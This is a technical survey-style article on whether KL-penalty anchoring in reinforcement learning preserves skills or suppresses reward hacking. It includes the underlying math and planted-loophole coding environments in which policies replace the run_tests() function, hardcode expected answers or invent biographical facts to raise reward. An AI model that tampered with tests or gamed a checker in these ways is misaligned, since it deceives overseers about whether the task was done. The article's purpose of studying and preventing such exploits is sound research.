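# Experimental designs that separate skill retention from exploit suppression in KL-anchored training

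## KL anchoring and the two things it might do

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. KL anchoring is a common addition that penalizes the model more as its behaviour moves further from that of the model training began with. Developers of language models have used it since the late 2010s, and it is also used to train game-playing agents. Some researchers expect the penalty to keep the model from losing abilities it already had, while others expect it to keep the model from exploiting mistakes in the scoring rule. Either effect would leave a better model at the end of training, so the usual experiment, which compares runs with and without the penalty, does not show which one occurred.

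### Training against a proxy reward

A policy π is the model under training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible output y given a prompt or situation x. The designers usually cannot score outputs by what they want, such as sound advice or working software, at the scale that training needs, so they use a proxy reward r(x, y) instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) considers three kinds of proxy for language models: reward models fitted to human preferences, fixed rules such as a check that the final answer matches the known one, and other language models acting as judges. The designers keep the true reward, a measure of what they want, out of training and use it to score the resulting policy.

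A loophole is a flaw that lets a policy earn proxy reward without doing the task, and an exploit is behaviour that earns reward through a loophole. In one run, Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics, with a model three times its size as judge. Although the judge had access to the correct answers, the policy learned to exploit it, and the true reward collapsed.

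Anchored training brings in a second, frozen model, the reference policy π_ref. This is usually the pretrained model, or a version of it that has already learned from human-written examples. The objective becomes:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is an average over the training prompts and the outputs that π produces. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, and a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. At β = 0 the reference policy drops out and only the proxy reward remains. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective as the common starting point for its survey of the field's methods.

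### What the penalty charges for

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single prompt it is:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, weighted by how often the trained policy produces that output. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

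Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, an honest answer that the reference policy gives 90% of the time and a shortcut that it gives 10% of the time. A trained policy with the same proportions has a KL divergence of zero from the reference. If training moves the policy to an even split, the honest answer contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29 and the shortcut contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80, for a total of 0.51 nats. The divergence is 2.30 nats for a policy that always takes the shortcut and 0.11 nats for one that never takes it.

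So the penalty is large when the trained policy often produces outputs that were rare under the reference policy, but small when it stops producing outputs that the reference policy produced occasionally. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this direction of the KL divergence the reverse KL. The forward KL swaps the two policies, and it would be infinite if the trained policy never produced an output that the reference policy sometimes did.

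In practice, the training code estimates the penalty by sampling outputs from the current policy and averaging their log-ratios, rather than summing over every possible text. In the even-split example, each honest sample would contribute −0.59 and each shortcut +1.61, which again average to 0.51. As *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also stresses, the penalty is an expectation under the learned policy, so it has no term for prompts outside the training set or for situations the policy has stopped reaching. If it preserves skills there, it does so indirectly, because the same network weights are used there and in the situations the penalty covers.

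Suppose the shortcut earns a proxy reward of 1 and the honest answer earns 0.5. Before any penalty, the reference policy, which uses the shortcut 10% of the time, scores 0.55, an even split scores 0.75, and the pure shortcut scores 1.00. With β = 0.1, the scores are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.77, so the pure shortcut is still the best of the three. With β = 0.5, they are 0.55, 0.49 and −0.15, so the reference policy is the best of the three. A closed formula gives the best policy overall for any β. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the shortcut being dishonest, so the penalty would act the same way against an excellent new method that the reference policy used 10% of the time.

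### Two reasons for the same term

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early and influential use of the objective for language models, says that the penalty "has several purposes". The penalty kept the outputs varied and kept the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In the writing tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the human raters had not been asked to judge. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives both main reasons together, preventing reward hacking and maintaining linguistic competence.

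When the proxy is a learned reward model, exploit suppression is the more common reason for KL anchoring. A reward model is accurate, at best, on outputs like those it was trained on. As the policy moves away from its starting point, its outputs become less like that training data, and because training selects for high scores, it also selects for the reward model's errors. Holding the policy near its starting point keeps its outputs in the range where the scores are meaningful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its per-token penalty as a way "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". The paper uses a separate method for lost skills, pretraining replay, which mixes gradients on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also introduces the penalty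 as a response to errors in the reward model.

Work on agents usually uses KL anchoring to retain skills. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a policy that learned Minecraft from recorded play and was then trained by reinforcement learning to obtain a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long sequence of intermediate items. Skills needed late in the sequence earn no reward at first, and the policy can lose them before they become useful. To prevent this, the researchers added a KL loss towards the frozen pretrained policy. The best agent trained with this loss crafted the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. When the loss was removed, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only early items such as logs and crafting tables. The paper says forgetting is the likely cause, which seems right, but it infers this from where progress stopped.

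*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes how an agent loses skills during fine-tuning. As the agent masters the part of a task it meets early, it gets worse, often catastrophically, at the part it rarely reaches. A method in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is designed solely for retention. It applies the KL penalty only to responses that a verifier has marked correct, because penalizing all responses would also tie the policy to the reference policy's wrong answers.

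### Why a rescue does not identify its cause

In each of two hypothetical training runs, a policy learns to repair faulty programs. All the training programs are short, and the proxy reward is the share that pass their tests. The true reward is the share actually repaired in a final evaluation on equal numbers of short and long programs. The reference policy repairs 60% of the short programs and 60% of the long ones.

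The tests are sound in the forgetting run. Without an anchor, the policy improves to 70% on the short programs but falls to 20% on the long ones, which it never trained on. Its true reward is the average of the two, 0.45.

In the loophole run, a bug in the test software counts any program that quits before the tests begin as a pass. Without an anchor, the policy learns to insert an early exit in a quarter of all programs, and it repairs 60% of the rest. Its proxy reward is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70, and its true reward is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45.

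Now repeat both runs with a β large enough to keep the policy at about the reference policy's level.

| Run | Proxy reward in training | True reward | Exploit rate | Skill with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting run, no anchor | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Loophole run, no anchor | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Either run, anchored | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The anchor raises the true reward by 0.15 in both cases. The two runs give identical proxy and true rewards, so an experimenter who recorded only those could not tell which explanation was right. Only the last two columns distinguish the cases. In the forgetting run, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls even though there was nothing to exploit, because the evaluation covers more than the training did. People often take this pattern as the mark of an exploit.

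### The causal paths

The anchor can raise the true reward in three ways. It can preserve skill, which lets the policy do more of the task. It can reduce exploitation directly by penalizing outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. It can also reduce exploitation indirectly by preserving skill, because a skilled policy can still earn reward by doing the task properly.

An anchor that only preserves skill can still reduce the exploit rate indirectly, as can any other method of preserving skill. Suppose the early exit fools the test software half the time, so an attempt earns 0.5 on average. If the policy can repair 60% of programs, honest work earns more and training will favour it. If the policy has forgotten how to repair all but 20%, the early exit earns more and training will favour that instead. The size of this indirect effect depends on the loophole. If the early exit worked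 every time, it would earn more than honest work at 60%, and preserving skill would at most slow the exploit down.

Exploit suppression here means only the part of a fall in the exploit rate that is not due to a difference in skill, so the fall alone is not evidence of suppression. Suppression is how much less often an anchored policy would use the loophole than an unanchored one if both had the same ability to do the task throughout training.

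Relying on an exploit can also weaken a skill. A policy that uses an early exit stops practising repairs, and the results on unvisited parts of a task suggest that its ability to make them may decay. An anchor that blocked the exploit would then preserve the skill indirectly. Experiments should measure both exploit use and skill at intervals during training, because measurements taken only at the end would not show which changed first.

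### What an experiment has to measure

Four quantities are needed for each run.

- The exploit rate, meaning the share of sampled outputs that use the loophole. This requires knowing what the loophole is. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and that human raters liked the results. They suspected that the models were exploiting the raters' reliance on simple checks, but copying is also a good way to be accurate, and without an agreed definition of the exploit there was no rate to report.
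- Skill with the loophole closed, meaning performance where the exploit no longer pays. A policy may go on attempting the exploit out of habit, which would look like lost ability, so it helps to count the attempts in this test as well.
- The true reward, because an anchor can suppress an exploit and still leave a worse policy. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training under a weak penalty was already reducing reward hacking. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.
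- The KL divergence that the policy actually reached. Ziegler and colleagues report that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to hit a chosen value. The figure bears on skill as well as on exploits: *RL's Razor* (2025) finds that divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets.

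### Why the answer matters

As of 2026, the KL penalty was still the most popular way to restrain the policy in training from human feedback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but several prominent recipes for reasoning models omit it. *DAPO* (2025) drops it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops it because a rule-based check of the answer, unlike a learned reward model, does not become less accurate as the policy changes.

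That second argument addresses only the worry about exploits. Even with a perfect answer-checker, a policy can forget skills that the training problems do not exercise, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this when β is zero. Rule-based rewards can also have loopholes. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies could focus too much on the format that such rules reward, and they consider dropping the KL penalty even riskier when the proxy is a reward model or a judge.

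If the KL anchor helps only by retaining skills, rehearsal of old material could replace it, and the policy could move as far as the task requires. If much of the benefit comes from suppressing exploits, a developer who replaces the anchor with rehearsal removes a safeguard, and benchmarks of general ability will not reveal the loss. The safeguard is crude. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without correcting the proxy, and recommends improving the reward itself. Improving the reward is probably the better remedy for a flaw someone has already found.

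## What theory predicts about anchoring and exploits

For a given reward and β, the anchored objective has a single optimal policy, given by a short formula. Under this formula, the anchor limits an exploit that receives more reward than an honest solution, but it does not change their relative probability when their rewards are equal. Trained models deviate from the formula, partly because they use the same weights for every prompt, and the deviations can go in either direction.

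### The best policy under the penalty

The formula is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and π* as the updated belief.

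To see why π* is the best policy, solve the formula for r(x, y) and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt this gives:

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The trained policy π now appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest at π = π*. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring output, or several if they tie, even with a perfect reward.

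Suppose a reference policy takes a shortcut 10% of the time and answers honestly otherwise, and the shortcut earns a reward of 1 while the honest answer earns 0.5. The policy that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty with weight β takes the shortcut 23% of the time at β = 0.5 and 94% of the time at β = 0.1.

Z(x) cancels when the formula is used to compare two outputs a and b for the same prompt:

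π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] · exp([r(x, a) − r(x, b)]/β)

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds between the two outputs are the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to explain why training does not make uncommon correct answers more common relative to other correct answers. The result applies equally to an uncommon exploit.

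### Equal pay and unequal pay

Suppose the reference policy solves a prompt honestly with probability 0.20, uses an exploit with probability 0.001 and otherwise fails. Honest solutions and exploits both earn a reward of 1, and failures earn 0. The exploit share, meaning the fraction of rewarded outputs that are exploits, is 0.001/0.201, or 0.5%, for every β. The exploit rate, meaning the fraction of all outputs that are exploits, rises from 0.1% towards 0.5% as β falls, because training replaces failures with both kinds of rewarded output.

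Now let the exploit earn 1.5. Its odds against the honest solution rise by a factor of exp(0.5/β).

| β | Exploit share, both earn 1 | Honest solutions, both earn 1 | Exploit share, exploit earns 1.5 | Honest solutions, exploit earns 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5% | 20% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 1.3% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 97% | 5.7% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99% | 43% | 57% |
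| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 99% | 1% |

When the exploit and the honest solution earn equal reward, weakening the anchor always helps, and a strong anchor mainly prevents the policy from learning to solve the prompt. When the rewards are unequal, the rate of honest solutions first rises as the anchor weakens, then collapses. Someone who tested only β = 0.5 and β = 0.2 would wrongly conclude that weakening the anchor is safe.

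The collapse occurs at the β where the exploit's extra reward equals its extra KL penalty. A policy that always produces an output with reference probability p has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference. This is 6.9 nats for the exploit and 1.6 for the honest solution, so the exploit's penalty is larger by 5.3β. Its reward is larger by 0.5, which exceeds the extra penalty once β is below about 0.094. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the same calculation in a simulation with two high-reward outputs. It predicted that the rarer output, which had the higher reward, would overtake the other at β ≈ 0.132, and this happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

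The rarer the exploit was under the reference policy, the more extra reward it needs to become likely under the anchored policy. If its reference probability is zero, no finite reward is enough. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the reference policy never produces a rewarded output for a prompt, the best anchored policy for that prompt is the reference policy.

A pretrained language model gives few outputs a probability of exactly zero, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this is a serious weakness. The model is trained to predict what people write, and in an unfamiliar situation a good predictor can't rule out behaviour that those people would never engage in. Simple behaviour should be especially hard to rule out. If a trusted person would never use an exploit but the predictor gives it a probability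 of 0.001, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the predictor and an infinite divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised predictor, a policy can get near-maximal reward with little KL divergence once something unprecedented has happened, however safely the people in the training data behaved. They also found that an agent anchored to the language model Mixtral-8x7B took advantage of the probability the model leaves on simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

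### Prompts the model cannot solve

Suppose the reference policy solves a prompt honestly with probability 0.00001 and uses the exploit with probability 0.001. If both earn the same reward, the exploit share of rewarded responses is 99% at every β, because the reference policy exploits 100 times as often as it solves the prompt honestly. The exploit rate across all responses does depend on β. It rises from 0.7% at β = 0.5, where nearly all responses fail, to 95% at β = 0.1.

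*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports this pattern in code training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks. About three tests per task decided the reward, and about a hundred more were used to find false positives, rewarded programs that failed these extra tests. The training compared programs in groups of eight samples from the same task. On fully leaky tasks, 94.6% of the rewarded programs in groups with mixed rewards were false positives. Only 14.9% of those groups contained an honest solution, compared with 98.8% on clean tasks.

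A policy that forgets how to solve a prompt ends up in the same position, so lost skills can raise the exploit share. The formula cannot predict which skills will be lost, because it gives the best policy for each prompt separately.

### Why pooled shares drift

Many experiments pool all rewarded outputs and report the fraction that are exploits. That number can move when nothing has changed within any prompt. Consider one easy prompt and one hard prompt, with equal pay for exploits and honest solutions:

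| Prompt | Honest, reference | Exploit, reference | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.49 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% |

Under the reference policy, the pooled exploit share is 0.02/0.52, or 3.8%, because most rewarded outputs come from the easy prompt. After long training with a weak anchor, nearly every output on both prompts earns reward, so the prompts count equally and the pooled share rises to 26%, even though the share within each prompt hasn't changed. The average of the two per-prompt shares is 26% throughout, so it correctly shows no change.

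An anchor slows this shift because it limits how much the hard prompt's success rate can rise. If experimenters compared pooled shares, the anchored run would then seem to have suppressed the exploit relative to honest work, even though it had only learned less. They can avoid this by computing the share for each prompt before averaging.

### What shared weights do to the prediction

*Wrong the Same Way*, by Li, Pandey and Chen, tests the equal-reward prediction with a two-layer transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies two digits between 2 and 9. There are only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers (the two-digit strings), so the researchers could compute the policy's probability for every answer to every prompt at every training step, without sampling error. After supervised training, the policy's accuracy was 0.441 and its exploit share, averaged over prompts, was 0.128.

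The checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer for each prompt, and rewarded both equally. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from each of the 64 prompts having its own to all 64 sharing one. The checker's error rate stayed the same. The formula predicts an exploit share of 0.128 in every case, and the researchers confirmed numerically that the best anchored policy keeps that share for every β from 0.05 to 2.

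Without a KL penalty, by contrast, the exploit share fell to 0.025 and accuracy reached 0.974 when each prompt had its own wrong answer. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, the average exploit share was 0.160 and accuracy was 0.840. The ten runs with a shared wrong answer varied widely, ending with exploit shares between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median was 0.11, which is below the starting level.

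This happens because each update changes weights that every prompt uses. When the policy gives a wrong answer that earns no reward on one prompt, training makes that answer less likely there and, through the shared weights, on other prompts too. An answer that earns reward on one prompt and fails on 63 therefore mostly becomes less likely, while an answer that earns reward on every prompt doesn't face this effect. To test this, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, starting from the same weights, and the exploit share no longer depended on how many prompts shared the wrong answer. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, the copies' exploit share fell by 0.090 and their accuracy was 0.959.

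So separate copies do not follow the formula either. For two equally paid answers to one prompt, plain gradient ascent favours whichever is already more probable, which is usually the right answer on prompts the policy can solve. The optimiser in the main experiment, Adam, does not follow that rule exactly, and the size of its steps mattered a great deal:

| Learning rate | Change in exploit share, separate wrong answers | Change in exploit share, one shared wrong answer |
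|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0.003 | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| 0.01 | +0.21 | +0.87 |

The shared wrong answer did better than the separate ones at all of these learning rates, but whether either rose above its starting level depended on the rate. At 0.01, even the separate wrong answers gained, and accuracy in that condition fell to 0.275. Comparing anchored and unanchored runs at a single learning rate could therefore show that the anchor lowers the exploit share, raises it or leaves it unchanged.

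An anchor pulls the policy back towards the reference's mix of right and wrong answers, which is why a β of 0.3 did harm when each prompt had its own wrong answer. The experiment clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but in a tiny network whose exploits came from supervised training. Nobody has measured how strong this kind of sharing is in a large language model.

The available results from language models fit the pattern loosely. Zhang's wrong programs were specific to their tasks, and without a KL anchor, false positives went from 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Some of these were failures of the extra tests, but Zhang verified about 48% as wrong code. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied an exploit that worked on every prompt. Their half-billion-parameter model had to replace digits according to rules, but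 the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. The model had first learned from an equal mix of correct answers and copied hints. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The two studies also differ in model, task and much else, so how widely the exploit worked is only one possible reason for the different results.

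The formula also assumes that the network can represent the best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes training a simple model, which chooses each symbol from the previous one alone, from eight starting points. Nearly all its outputs became valid, but their variety collapsed, and the policy ended much further from the filtered reference distribution than the best policies the model could represent. Training could likewise change the relative probabilities of an exploit and an honest solution even when both earn the same reward.

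### Limits on the size of the change

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the exploit share to grow when the checker pays exploits and correct outputs equally and training follows the exact gradient without a penalty. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of three groups of outputs: correct, exploiting and rejected. With q as the exploit share, it grows when:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

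The first term can have either sign. It is positive if weight changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct outputs. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so an exploit that is already common tends to become more common.

For anchored training, they bound how far the exploit rate can move from its reference level:

|exploit rate − reference exploit rate| ≤ √(KL/2)

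If a policy ends 0.02 nats from the reference, its exploit rate can differ from the reference's by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound is 100 percentage points, which is no constraint. If training starts at the reference policy, the divergence can be at most (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial rate of rewarded outputs. In the worked example p₀ is 0.201, so for any β below about 0.4 this limit exceeds 2 nats and places no constraint on the exploit rate.

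The bound applies to changes in both directions, because the KL penalty does not depend on which rewarded outputs are correct. If the correct outputs and the exploits were swapped while the checker's verdicts stayed the same, training would proceed identically. Moya and colleagues prove that no method relying only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee, in every such case, fewer exploits without fewer correct outputs. An anchor can still help on a particular task, most likely when the reference policy rarely exploits the checker.

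### When a small divergence buys unlimited reward

The results so far apply to rewards with an upper limit, but learned reward models can give scores without one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the anchor can then fail completely if the proxy reward's error, its difference from the true reward, is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function.

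Suppose that, under the reference policy, the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t³ for large t. Another policy could raise that chance to 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least about 10, because it gains more than t with probability 10/t. The KL divergence would be about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. Making the errors rarer and more extreme therefore brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without reducing the gain. The same is true if 10 is replaced with any larger number, so the gain can be arbitrarily large.

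If the true reward is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, a policy this close to the reference has almost the same average true reward as the reference. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward barely changes. The formula for π* also fails, because Z(x) is infinite for every β and no best policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues prove a more favourable result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the anchor then lets the policy's expected true reward grow without limit. The result depends on independence, which they think real reward models lack, because outputs with large errors may also be worse. They give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but selecting for a high proxy score still yields no gain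 in true reward.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of the possible sequences, but it found no sign that heavy tails explain the exploits people have seen in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply to pass/fail checks, whose rewards have a ceiling. Even for heavy-tailed errors, it shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers adjust β to hold the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then gain most by making its rare exploits more extreme.

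Other penalties have better guarantees than KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence, a related measure of distance, prevents the proxy reward from inflating without bound for a broad class of heavy tails, and that a chi-squared divergence penalty can give a lower bound on the true reward.

### Predictions an experiment can test

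The most precise prediction is that, for each prompt, the log-odds of the exploit against the honest solution should form a straight line when plotted against 1/β, provided training runs to convergence at each value of β. The slope should equal the exploit's reward minus the honest solution's, and the intercept should equal the reference policy's log-odds. If the two rewards are equal, the line should be flat. If an anchor lowers the exploit share even when the rewards are equal, the cause must be something the formula omits, such as shared weights, unfinished training or better skill retention.

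Experiments can distinguish the KL anchor from other methods of keeping skills by varying how rare an exploit is under the reference policy. For example, two planted loopholes could give the same reward while the reference policy uses one ten times as often as the other. The anchor penalizes the rarer exploit more, whereas rehearsal of old material adds no such penalty. Unanchored runs are necessary for comparison because a policy also takes longer to discover a rare exploit, and researchers could mistake that delay for suppression in a short run.

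Exploits should be concentrated on prompts the reference policy cannot solve, even when exploits and correct solutions earn the same reward. If the anchor works by preserving skills, its benefit should appear on prompts that the reference policy could solve but the unanchored policy has forgotten how to solve, and not on prompts that neither could ever solve.

The anchor's effect should also depend on how many prompts a loophole works on. If a loophole works on only a few prompts and unanchored training already makes its use rarer than at the start, adding the anchor should make its use more common than it would be without the anchor. The anchor should more often reduce the use of a loophole that works on every prompt. Establishing either result requires running the experiment at several learning rates.

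If the reward has no upper bound, capping the scores should remove the heavy-tailed failure, but raising β should not reliably remove it. If the anchor helps only by limiting how far the policy moves, an unanchored run stopped early at the same KL divergence as an anchored run should have the same exploit rate and true reward.

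## Environments with a planted loophole

To tell exploit suppression from skill retention, experimenters need to identify which outputs are exploits and be able to remove the loophole. They can do both if they build the loophole into the reward themselves. Several groups published environments with planted loopholes in 2025 and 2026, mostly for programming tasks. They built them to study monitoring, forecasting or the behavior of finished models rather than KL anchoring, so most need some changes before experimenters can use them to study it.

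### What the loophole has to provide

A fixed rule should detect the exploit. If people or a language model judge each output, their mistakes affect the measured exploit rate, and an anchor could change that rate just by changing how the outputs are worded.

Experimenters should be able to open and close the loophole without changing the prompts, the reward for honest work or the training settings. Otherwise, a difference between runs with the loophole open and runs with it closed could come from whatever else changed.

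The reference policy should use the loophole very rarely, since a strong anchor holds the exploit rate near its starting level. But the starting rate can't be zero, or training would have no exploits to reinforce.

The environment must allow honest solutions to earn the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that changes the tests of existing coding problems so that no honest program can pass. Every passing program is therefore a cheat, which makes labelling easy. But because honest solutions earn no reward on these tasks, training on them could not show whether a policy that keeps its skills has less to gain from exploits.

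Training without an anchor also has to find the loophole, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### Replacing the tests

The environment that comes closest to meeting these criteria uses programming exercises from the website LeetCode. The environment's makers released a first version in December 2025, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, added a medical-advice task. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives the fullest description.

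The policy, a small open model named Qwen3-4B, writes a Python program for each problem. The training software then calls a function named run_tests(), which holds the real tests and raises an error if the program fails one. The prompt mentions the function's name but does not show its contents or mention that it can be replaced. If the policy's program defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one. A replacement that does nothing raises no errors, so the program passes.

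A program earns 3 points for passing whichever version of run_tests() the software calls, and 0.5 for compiling. An honest solution and one that successfully replaces run_tests() therefore both earn 3.5, while a wrong program usually earns 0.5. The researchers also run each program against the real tests, and label it an exploit if it passes its own run_tests() but fails the real one.

Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its outputs. Each training step used 256 outputs, 16 for each of 16 problems, so at that rate an attempt would appear about once every four or five steps. These rare attempts were enough for exploits to outnumber correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps in every run of the first version. On test problems, the trained policies exploited the loophole about 79% of the time, compared with about 0% for policies trained with the loophole closed.

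During training, the function was always called run_tests(). At test time, the researchers drew another name from a list, such as verify_answer(). A policy that had only memorised a definition of run_tests() would not have replaced the renamed function, so the 79% shows that the policies had learned to take the name from the prompt.

In another 14% of test outputs, the program was correct but also replaced the test function. Only 7% of outputs left the function alone, so at least two-thirds of the correct programs tampered with it. Both kinds of correct program earn the same reward, so under the formula for the best anchored policy, the share of correct programs that tamper would have stayed below 1%, where it started. Tampering probably spread because the same replacement works on every problem. A policy that can't distinguish its correct programs from its incorrect ones also earns more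 reward by replacing the tests every time.

In the first version, the researchers removed both the loophole and the sentence naming the test function from the closed runs, so the policies in the open and closed runs saw different prompts. An anchoring experiment should keep that sentence in both conditions and change only whether the software accepts a replacement test function.

Wong and colleagues open the loophole in their biography-writing task more cleanly, by doubling the reward for detail without changing any prompts. This leads the policy to invent facts. Detecting the invented facts is less exact, because language models have to extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. Human checkers agreed with the models' verdicts 88.5% of the time.

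### How weak the anchor was

Wong and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.001 in their training settings, so their baseline runs were anchored, but so weakly that the penalty could hardly have mattered. If a policy goes from exploiting 0.09% of the time to exploiting every time, and keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among exploiting responses, its KL divergence from the reference is about 7 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is 0.007 points, while the reward for an exploit is 3 points higher than for a failed program.

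The training algorithm, GRPO, rescales these rewards by comparing each output's reward with the others for the same problem and dividing the differences by their standard deviation. After rescaling, an exploit still scores about 2 or more above a failed program, so β would have to be hundreds of times larger for the penalty to match the gain.

The runs show that a very weak anchor does not prevent this exploit, but the effect of a strong one remains unknown. An experiment on anchoring would need new runs at β = 0 and at much larger values. If the new runs kept the original training method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's existing weights fixed, even those at β = 0 would be somewhat constrained. LoRA may limit both forgetting and exploitation, so either every condition should use it or none should.

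### A second loophole on the same problems

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, kept the test-replacement loophole and added a second one to the same pool of LeetCode problems. With the second loophole, the reward also accepts any program that passes the few examples printed in the prompt, so a policy can exploit it by writing the expected answers into its code. They recorded 305 runs with the first loophole and 20 with the second, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

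The aim was to predict the onset of exploitation, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the outputs are exploits. The exploit rate before training was a poor predictor, since one policy with a higher rate took longer to reach onset than another with a lower rate. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs sampled per problem also changed the timing, and onset varied between repeated runs with the same settings. Anchored and unanchored runs therefore need to match on all of these settings, and each condition needs several runs.

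The difficulty of the problems and their order both affect exploitation. Wong and colleagues found that all runs on their standard problems ended in exploitation, but only 60% did on an easier set, where the starting policy's success rate was 49% instead of 20%. This is probably because more honest solutions competed with the exploit. Deng and colleagues found that ordering the same problems from easy to hard made exploitation start earlier than many other orders did. They suggest that this order bunches the hard problems together late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit.

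Deng and colleagues also measured how often the starting policy exploited each problem, using 1,024 samples per problem for the test-replacement loophole and 256 for the other. Most of the theoretical predictions about anchoring depend on these per-problem rates, but experimenters seldom collect enough samples to estimate them. The default β was again 0.001, and some settings went up to 0.01, but the published results do not compare the two values. The researchers plan to release the data, which would allow a first comparison. Even at 0.01, though, the penalty for always exploiting would be only about 0.07.

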